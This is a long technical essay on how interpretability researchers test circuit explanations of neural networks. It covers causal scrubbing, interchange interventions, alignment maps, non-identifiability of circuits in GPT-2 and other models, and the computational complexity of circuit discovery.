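Interchange interventions check what happens when a variable changes, while causal scrubbing starts from the changes that should make no difference. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research introduced it in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. If a component responds only to one property of the input, it should be possible to replace its activation with the one it has on any other input with the same property, without affecting the result.

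A hypothesis in this method consists of the network's computational graph G, a simpler graph I whose nodes stand for properties a person can understand, and a correspondence c that assigns each node of I to a part of G. Parts of G with no counterpart in I count as unimportant.

One case study used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings it was right 99.99% of the time. A balanced string has to pass two checks. In the count test, the string must contain as many opening as closing brackets. In the horizon test, a reader going from right to left must never have seen more opening than closing brackets. The team's first hypothesis was that two attention heads, 1.0 and 2.0, perform the count test and that head 2.1 performs the horizon test. (Head 2.1 is head 1 of layer 2, with both numbers starting from 0.)

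To scrub the network, the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. It picks a reference string at random. The correct label for this string is the standard for judging the final output.
2. For head 2.1 it picks another string at random from those with the same result on the horizon test. For heads 1.0 and 2.0 it picks strings with the same result on the count test.
3. If the hypothesis also covers where a head gets its information, the algorithm repeats step 2 one level down. Suppose head 2.0 relies on head 0.0 for the count. The algorithm then picks a new string for head 0.0 that agrees with the one it has just picked for head 2.0.
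4. For unimportant parts it picks any string at all.
5. It runs the network with each part receiving its own string, and measures the loss, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability.

Sometimes one component feeds several others, which may require it to run on different strings. The algorithm therefore first rewrites the network as a tree, with a separate copy of the component for each path to the output.

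The result is the share of loss recovered:

R = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the normal loss, here 0.0003. L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly shuffled among the strings, here 4.30. R is 100% if scrubbing doesn't increase the loss, and 0% if it increases the loss as much as shuffling does.

| Hypothesis about the bracket classifier | Loss recovered |
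| --- | --- |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 perform the count test, and head 2.1 performs the horizon test | 88% |
| The same, except that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 93% |
| The second hypothesis, plus the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get this information from head 0.0 | 88% |
| The final version, with more detailed claims about how the network represents information | 72% |

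The score tends to fall as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and so can fail in more ways. The highest-scoring version is therefore not necessarily the best explanation. In the third row, replacing head 0.0's output with its output on a random string still recovered 84%, so the claim about what that head contributes accounted for only four points.

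These percentages also look better than they are. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, or about 87% on the same scale. The two results of 88% are barely above this, and the final version, with a loss of 1.22, is below it. The team accepted that they should have reported this comparison. However, the scrubbed network gives very confident answers, which raise the loss sharply when they are wrong, and one of the researchers expected that rescaling its outputs would let it do much better than the constant guess.

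The other case study was about induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". On the usual account, a previous token head records at B that the token before it was A, and an induction head then attends to the position with that record and copies the token there. If this is right, the previous token head's output at B should be interchangeable with its output on any other text with A in the same place. The scrubbed model did much worse than this account predicts, and one of the researchers concluded that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed.

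In the discussion under Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, one of its authors later wrote that the induction and bracket experiments had produced numbers "like 20% and 50%", lower than the published bracket scores. He no longer knew whether such numbers meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. For anything much lower, he thought researchers needed a separate measure of success, such as whether the explanation helps them construct inputs that make the model fail.

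### What a passing score leaves open

Even a perfect score would not prove a hypothesis. For example, the claim that the bracket network's output depends on whether the string is balanced describes no mechanism, but it still recovers 100%. This is because it allows the algorithm to replace the output on one balanced string with the output on another, which leaves the loss unchanged.

The same problem arises for different algorithms that produce identical results. Quicksort and mergesort both sort lists, so a hypothesis that treats the whole sorting procedure as a single node would pass for a network that uses either. The test can only support as much of the mechanism as the hypothesis specifies. One reader of *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* pointed out that the method can distinguish the two algorithms if the hypothesis is more detailed. If it divides quicksort into stages, scrubbing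 will worsen the performance of a network that uses mergesort.

A hypothesis can also score well when it names the wrong property, if that property usually coincides with the right one. The first bracket hypothesis left out the check on the opening bracket and still recovered 88%. That figure gave no sign of the omission, and the team found the improvement by separately examining what the heads contribute to the output.

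Scrubbing also tests only changes that should be harmless under the hypothesis, never changes that should matter. A hypothesis can therefore pass even if it overstates how much a component depends on. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters to every component allows no swaps and gets a perfect score. Interchange interventions do test changes that should matter. In the addition example, the swap has to change the output from 6 to 12. When a reader suggested adding such a check to scrubbing, one of the researchers liked the idea but warned that it might push the network into states it never normally enters, where even a correct explanation could fail.

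Finally, R is an average, so harmful and helpful swaps can cancel out. One proposed remedy is to replace random swaps with the most damaging ones the hypothesis allows. This resembles uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's search for the inputs on which a circuit does worst.

The method does make it possible to state openly what an explanation leaves out. Suppose f(x) is a simple description of what an MLP layer does. Researchers can rewrite the layer as

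MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

which is always true, and then test the claim that the second term, the remainder, is unimportant. The bracket team did this with head 0.0. They predicted its output from the proportion of opening brackets and treated the prediction error as unimportant, which hardly changed the loss. A remainder can fail to matter for the loss on this set of strings, however, and still matter for other inputs or for another measure of behaviour.

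### How much depends on the intervention

All of these tests replace some activations with others, so their results depend on the choice of replacement, as Miller and colleagues found with the IOI circuit. Hu and colleagues later treat this dependence as general to the field and place it before all their other principles. They cite evidence that the results of swapping experiments vary with how researchers corrupt the input and which measure they use.

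They compare it with experiments on songbirds. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately stops the bird from singing, while permanently destroying the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that receive signals from this one, so the silencing experiment alone would exaggerate the region's own contribution to singing. In neural networks, the backups that take over after an ablation also distort the measurement, and how much they compensate varies from input to input.

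No single replacement rule avoids the problem. Mild interventions, which keep activations close to normal, may not distinguish between explanations. For example, subcircuits 34 and 44 both looked fine when activations outside them were changed within the normal range. Stronger interventions distinguish more but produce states that never occur in ordinary use. Extreme values broke all the subcircuits in that network, but this may be weak evidence of how the network handles its four ordinary inputs. It makes sense to trust a conclusion more if it holds under several replacement rules, and to check whether the explanation was meant to cover the states each rule creates.

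### Patching a direction instead of a neuron

So far each variable has had its own neurons. Often a network spreads several variables over the same ones. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose values two neurons store at an angle of 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Swapping y₁ between runs would change part of the information about both inputs. To change the information about only one input, researchers can rotate the activations into new coordinates, one for x₁ and one for x₂, swap the coordinate of interest, and rotate back. In practice they don't know the angle, so a method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by training it to make the swaps succeed. According to Asiaee, work published in 2023 extended the method to large language models.

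Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that a learned direction can pass the test although the network doesn't use it. A very small network is enough to show how. It receives a number u and has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = u, but nothing later reads h₁.
- h₂ = 0 on every input, although the output would respond to it if it changed.
- h₃ = u.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it always equals u, and h₃ contributes all of it. Patching the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally gives h₁ + h₂ its value from the source run and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ as they are in the base run. If u = 1 in the base run and u = 5 in the source run, h₁ + h₂ becomes 5 and h₁ − h₂ stays at 1. Hence h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

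The patched network gives exactly the answer for the source input, as if the direction carried u. But h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is always 0 in normal use, so swapping either neuron alone would change nothing. The patch changes the output by transferring information from h₁ to h₂, which does affect the output when it isn't 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion and reported cases of it in GPT-2 small, including on the IOI task. To detect it, researchers can remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation and then repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves only h₂, and the effect disappears. The patch on h₃, the neuron that actually carries u, still works because there is nothing to remove.

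In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, they argued, so researchers who searched for illusions would reject some good explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and his co-authors trained and evaluated their directions.

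The reply weakens the claim that such directions are always misleading, but the small example doesn't depend on how the direction was trained. It shows that a successful patch can create a route to the output that the network does not otherwise use. A direction found by optimising for successful patches therefore needs further evidence, such as repeating the test without the unread part, before it counts as part of the mechanism.

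### Evaluation today

Most of these methods date from 2021 to 2024 and are still in use. Barez and colleagues name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check that a circuit is causally responsible for a behaviour. They report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary (ablating it degrades the behaviour) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated). In practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

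Their sufficiency score is the same kind of ratio as Wang and colleagues' 87%. It measures how closely the circuit's output matches the model's, so it can be high even when the account of what the parts do is wrong. The necessity score doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that the parts matter but not what they do.

Barez and colleagues therefore propose a wider set of checks. Researchers would swap the circuit's activations between inputs that call for different behaviours and see whether the output changes to match. They would compare every necessity and sufficiency score with that of a random, equally large set of components, and measure how much ablating the circuit damages unrelated behaviours. They would also repeat the analysis with other random seeds, other settings and reworded prompts. Shared benchmarks already include some of these checks. RAVEL, for example, uses interchange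 interventions to test whether a method has found the features that carry a given concept.

Common practice falls short of these recommendations. Barez and colleagues find that many new methods lack a systematic comparison with simple alternatives, and that researchers often show how understandable an explanation is while paying less attention to whether it matches the mechanism. Barez and colleagues also expect the thresholds for success to need calibration and accept that other measures may suit particular cases better, so even the full set of checks would leave some choices to the researcher.

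## Structural hypotheses, and what happens without them

A structural hypothesis is an assumption that a method makes but does not test. We can check whether an assumption is one by asking whether the method would still return an answer that looks as good as usual if the assumption were false. If it would, the answer is no evidence for the assumption.

Many circuit searches, for example, score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the highest-ranked edges. This returns one circuit whether the network handles the prompts in one way or five, so "one mechanism per task" is a structural hypothesis. The claim in the addition example that L₁ holds x + y is not a structural hypothesis, because the swap would expose it if it were false.

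Some assumptions fall in between. A search for the smallest circuit that recovers 80% of the model's score always returns a circuit, but that circuit would be large if the behaviour needed most of the network. Its size is therefore some evidence about sparsity. But a small circuit shows only that a small part of the network is enough under one replacement rule, and the network itself may use much more.

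The table lists five common structural hypotheses. An assumption is stronger the more mechanisms it rules out.

| Assumption | Where it comes in | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | Choosing the nodes of the graph | Heads, MLP layers or neurons are fine enough to trace what affects the output | Each unit has a single role |
| Sparsity | Keeping the smallest circuit that scores well | A small part of the network is enough for the behaviour | The smallest sufficient part is the mechanism |
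| One mechanism per task | Averaging over a task's examples | Most examples rely on largely the same components | Every example relies on one mechanism, and nothing else in the network could do the task |
| Linear features | Patching directions | The variables under study lie along directions | Every feature the network uses lies along a direction |
| A known algorithm | Interchange interventions, causal scrubbing | The right algorithm is among the candidates | Only the right algorithm can pass the test |

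*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) supports sparsity by citing pruning studies, which suggest that only a fraction of a network's neurons and connections are critical to its performance. It also points out that nobody has a systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so the strong version of the linear features hypothesis is probably false.

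### Testing the assumption of one mechanism per task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what a standard search does when this assumption is false. They mixed equal parts of addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which a prompt says which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a circuit for each task alone, and then for a single circuit on the mixture, each with 5% of the model's edges. The scores below are values of F, a normalised score that is 1 when a circuit does as well as the whole model.

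| Circuit found on | F on addition | F on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| The mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. But the search on the mixture returned one circuit with good scores on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. It is mostly the two circuits combined, but you can't tell this from its scores. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks, in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and with two other ways of scoring edges.

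Nobody would mix addition and boxes by accident, so it matters more whether this happens within a single task. To find out, they wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two in an IOI prompt), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the domain (single letters instead of names). For two variants i and j, they measured how much worse i's circuit does on j than j's own circuit does:

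Δ = F(circuit j on variant j) − F(circuit i on variant j)

They counted a circuit as failing to transfer only when Δ exceeded the noise in the scores. Of the 136 pairs they compared across the three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

Those seven pairs are the best evidence that a single task can have several mechanisms. A one-way transfer is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. The object's position made a large difference there. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. For IOI, neither circuit transferred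 in 4 of 21 pairs. For completing repeated sequences, all nine pairs transferred both ways, so changing a task's surface form doesn't always change the mechanism.

The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, sorts the prompts into groups before the search and then finds a circuit for each group. In the version that Rai and colleagues tested, the sorting works like this:

1. For each prompt, score every edge by its estimated effect on the output.
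2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in it.
3. Compress each record to 20 numbers.
4. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar records.

On a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, this gave seven groups, and none contained prompts from both tasks. The circuits for the IOI groups did well on IOI and scored near zero on almost everything else. Random groups produced circuits that worked on both tasks.

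The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, clustering mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits also divided by variant, clearly in four pairs and less clearly in a fifth, but random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

The method also relies on structural hypotheses. K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the network has that many mechanisms. Within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants, because their automatic criterion split the data too finely. They also have to assume that the edge scores reflect the mechanism, so they treat the groups as hypotheses, which the comparison with random groups does test. The method is still an improvement on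 a search that can't return more than one circuit.

### An unrestricted map can match any algorithm

The next assumption to weaken is linearity. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear, as its alignment map. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map φ can be any invertible function. The test still applies φ to a layer's activations, swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, undoes φ, and lets the network finish its computation.

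They prove that some map will make the network match any algorithm for its task perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

1. **The inputs are countable.** It must be possible to put them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of text.
2. **No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.** For transformers with random initial weights, Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.
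3. **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible output, some activations in the layer must produce it. This can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.
4. **The network has room for the algorithm.** It needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the variables.
5. **The network solves the task.** "Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network.

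The result covers interventions that set a variable to a value it could take on some input or as a result of other such interventions. Researchers normally use interventions of this kind.

As a simplified example, suppose a network adds three digits x, y and z by computing y + z first, and we want to match it to an algorithm that computes x + y first. Every input has its own activations, so the map can include a lookup table from activations to x + y. One coordinate of its output holds this sum, and the others identify the whole input. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the swap produces the combination "partial sum 9, input (1, 2, 3)". No normal run produces this combination, so we can define the map to translate it into any unused activations. By condition 3, there are activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. If the map uses those, the network passes, even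 though only the map computes x + y.

Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. They therefore trained some maps, using invertible neural networks for the flexible ones.

One experiment used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer, which takes four vectors and classifies whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. With linear maps, two algorithms that compute one or both equalities as intermediate steps matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the first two. With a flexible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network keeps these results depended on restricting the maps to linear ones. The flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80% even on a network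 with random weights. A third algorithm, which copies x₁ and then computes the answer in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small for it.

The other main experiment used IOI and the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the 160 and 410 million parameter models learn the task, but a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map was nearly perfect on this model from the beginning of training, while a linear map came close to perfect only once training had finished.

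A network with random weights has learned nothing about names, so its perfect score must come from the map. The evidence for this case is experimental. The theorem doesn't cover it, because a random network doesn't satisfy condition 5.

An important limit of these experiments is that the map failed when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. It worked on new prompts with familiar names, so it had apparently learned something about those names rather than a general way to read the variable. A researcher who required the map to work on new names would have rejected it.

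The "dilemma" of the title is that researchers who use linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores in another form, but if they use flexible maps they will find almost anything they look for. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps are right but say that they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps' scores in Pythia seem to support this intuition, since they roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But the scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have been learning some of the task too.

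### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Flexible maps are not the only source of the problem. Méloux and colleagues worked with networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations instead of training a search to find them. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Fix the behaviour to explain and the criteria for a good explanation.
2. Call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network.
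3. List the candidates and count how many meet the criteria perfectly.
4. If incompatible candidates pass, the criteria do not determine the explanation.

They call this non-identifiability, by analogy with statistical models whose parameters the data cannot determine.

Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Starting from circuits, they ran every subgraph on its own and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates. A neuron often allows more than one reading. Suppose it outputs x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". The readings of later neurons have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8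 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from algorithms, taking two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

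I wouldn't be a fair reading to treat all 45,543 interpretations as rival theories.

Some of the circuits probably differ only by a connection that has no effect. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the number of circuits, because two different algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that we can't use the score to choose between them.

Training networks to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations a little, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is better evidence about complex data than about network size. The researchers accept that large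 language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a real language model. Their two IOI subgraphs, with only 4.1% of their edges in common, came from a search that trains an on–off switch for every edge. The full set of switches is called a mask. Training minimises a sum of four penalties:

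L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes using many edges. The third penalizes leaving behind a network that can still do the task without the subgraph, and the fourth penalizes reusing edges from an earlier subgraph. The λs set how much each term counts. GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

The two subgraphs share 96 edges, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share. Without the penalty for reuse, two searches had 18.5% of their edges in common. The search tends to return to some of the same edges, but most edges differ between searches.

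Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times with the penalty. The subgraphs had about 930 edges each and together used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against the idea that a model has one privileged mechanism for each task. Other methods were unstable too. ACDC, for example, returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it went through the heads in each layer.

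Those 11 edges weaken the argument, though, because with everything else set to zero, the model chooses the right name more than 90% of the time. The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so it can be low even when the edges that contribute most are the same. Rai and colleagues also found that overlap was a poor guide to function. Median overlap was 54% for circuits that transferred both ways and 55% for those that transferred only one way.

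Chen and colleagues extracted a subgraph of three edges from the 11, and it selects the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The subgraph connects only the head's value input, which determines what the head passes on, and leaves out the query and key inputs, which determine where it attends.

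This suggests how the three edges might work. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With no input to its query and key, the head can't favor any token, so it should attend evenly across the prompt. It would then lower each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. The repeated name occurs twice, so its logit would fall more, leaving the right name with the higher logit. This is an inference from the wiring, and the experiments did not test it. If it is correct, the three edges solve the task with a head that normally lowers the right answer's logit.

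Chen and colleagues then asked whether any of the three edges is indispensable. They removed them from the full model, with these results:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, then. The three edges form one chain, so removing any of them breaks it, but the damage appears only with the second removal. The damage therefore can't come simply from losing the chain. The edges must also matter through other routes, or removing them must disrupt something else. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model is biased toward the wrong name.

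The claim that the model doesn't need the three edges has weaker support. When Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, they found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. They found good subgraphs after splitting the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, and concluded that the edges had seemed essential only because IOI combines two tasks. But the split makes the task much easier, because the right answer is always the first name in one group and always the second in the other. A subgraph could get every prompt in a group right by position, without detecting a repeated name.

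### Does a mask find a mechanism or build one?

Chen and colleagues claim that the mechanisms they find coexist in normal operation. Their main evidence is that each subgraph works with everything else set to zero, which is itself far from normal operation. Choosing which of about 32,500 edges to keep is also a kind of training, so it could create a solution that the network doesn't normally use.

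The removal results bear on this. When Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph from GPT-2 small, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the level of a coin toss. But 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges were still there. If the second subgraph were an independent mechanism, the model should have kept working. There are at least three possible reasons why it didn't:

- **The shared edges matter most.** The 96 edges that went missing from the second subgraph may include ones it can't do without. Removing just the three core edges from IOI subgraphs lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%.
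- **The rest of the network interferes.** The search chose the second subgraph to work while everything else was silent. After the removal, some 30,000 other edges are still active, and many of them carry signals that the removal has distorted.
- **The search was trained to cause this.** One of the four penalties rewards subgraphs whose removal breaks the model. The first subgraph may therefore contain edges that do little for the task but cause a lot of disruption when they go.

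These could all be true at once. Removing only the 1,062 edges that the first subgraph does not share with the second could help separate them. If the model then did well, the shared edges would be the likely cause. Training a mask on a GPT-2 with random weights would also help, much as Sutter and colleagues did with alignment maps. Any success there would show how much mask training can achieve when the model has no learned circuit to find.

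So far, the 11 recurring edges suggest that the search finds some real structure in the model. But the second subgraph's failure after the removal and the odd route through head 10.7 suggest that much of the rest is an artifact of the mask. If so, the study is better evidence that the usual tests accept many subgraphs than that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for IOI.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for low-overlap circuits. It has three premises:

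1. Each edge makes its own contribution to the logits, and the contributions approximately add up.
2. The full model prefers its answer by some minimum margin, and a circuit changes the logits by less than half of that margin, so the answer stays the same.
3. There are so many possible sets of edges that some two of them, with little in common, must have nearly the same total effect.

The third premise shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The second premise assumes that they agree with the full model. The argument makes it plausible that good circuits have good alternatives, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 small has two good circuits.

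### Restricting the search, asking for more, or accepting several answers

One response is to restrict which maps the search may use. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is encoded linearly, and otherwise making some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They admit that researchers faced the same trade-off with probes and never settled it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

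Another option is to demand more of an explanation. Testing an unrestricted map on inputs it was not fitted to can help, as the failure on new names shows. More interventions of the usual kind won't help, because the map in the theorem passes all of them. For circuits, a stricter target also seems to help. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34.0%. Chen and colleagues think this stability is only apparent, because the extra edges serve the model's general output and not the task. The higher overlap could equally mean that there are fewer wrong ways to meet a stricter target.

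Méloux and colleagues would go further and return to the full definition of causal abstraction, in effect asking for a total explanation, one that covers all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. This standard would count against a subgraph that works only when the rest of the network is inactive, but it would make explanations much harder to find and check.

The last reply is to accept several explanations. If two circuits both help researchers predict and control a model, it may not matter which one is "the" mechanism. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison doesn't fit the IOI subgraphs very well, because they make different predictions. If the second subgraph were the whole mechanism, removing edges that belong only to the first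 should do no harm, which researchers can test.

Two circuits may also be complementary rather than rival explanations. The outputs of a transformer's components add up, so each circuit could supply part of the same answer. A total explanation would then have to include both, and perhaps many more. The 20 subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found cover about 23% of the model's edges in total, and nobody has described what those edges do.

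## The cost of finding a circuit and of proving that it explains

A network graph with E edges has 2^E subgraphs. The graph of GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges, so its number of subgraphs has almost 9,800 digits. Even if we only choose which of the 144 attention heads to keep, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁶ years.

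A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. There are too many routes between two cities to list, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most routes without examining them. The difficulty of finding a circuit therefore depends on whether a search can do the same for most candidate circuits.

### Which searches have no shortcut

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many circuit search problems have no efficient algorithm that solves every case, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a separate unit.

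In the basic problem, we have a network, one input and a number u, and we want a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on that input when it runs alone. This problem is NP-complete. We can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it once. But if a method could always find such a circuit in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, we could also use it to solve a large family of other problems in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time method is known for those.

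The problem becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, as a total explanation would. Even checking a proposed circuit can then take too long, because there are too many inputs to try. Finding such a circuit is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Adolfi and his co-authors think this gap in difficulty partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test set and fail on other inputs.

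They classified many other questions in the same way, including these:

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every working circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
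| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many circuits of at most u neurons match the network? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit works but fails without one particular neuron? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The coNP classes are defined the same way, except that a "no" answer is easy to check instead of a "yes", and #P is the counterpart for counting problems. Several of these questions came up earlier in other forms. The third is about parts that every mechanism for the behaviour needs, and the fourth is about backups.

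Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't help. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that the basic problem is W[1]-hard even with respect to network depth and circuit size together. This makes it very unlikely that there is a method whose running time grows steeply with the size of the circuit but only mildly with the size of the network.

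Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the smallest working circuit much easier to find. Researchers considered five kinds of approximation for this problem and ruled out all of them. One guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size, and another gets within any chosen percentage of that size by running longer. The other three allow a method to occasionally fail or run slowly. The five don't include looser guarantees, such as never returning a circuit more than twice the smallest size.

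The most encouraging result, in the last row of the table, is that there is a simple way to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a circuit that works together with one neuron it can't work without. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some single removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one, because the full network works and the empty one fails. Binary search finds such a removal by testing the circuit left after half the removals, then continuing in the second half if that circuit works and in the first half if it fails. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests.

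However, a quasi-minimal circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and his co-authors argue that ACDC, which drops edges one by one, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the circuit-finding problem.

### Why trained networks might be easier

A worst-case result means that every fast method fails on some networks, but those may not be the networks anyone wants to explain. Most of the proofs encode a known hard problem in a network built for the purpose, and a trained network may have structure that makes the search easier.

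Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many practical cases. Some of the circuit problems for given inputs are also NP-complete, so we can translate them into formulas and use those programs. This won't work for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete version unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

Adolfi and his co-authors accept that trained networks could be easier but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree or return circuits with unnecessary parts. I don't put much weight on this evidence. Two methods can also disagree because the network has several equally good circuits or because the methods use different replacement rules, and neither reason is related to computing time.

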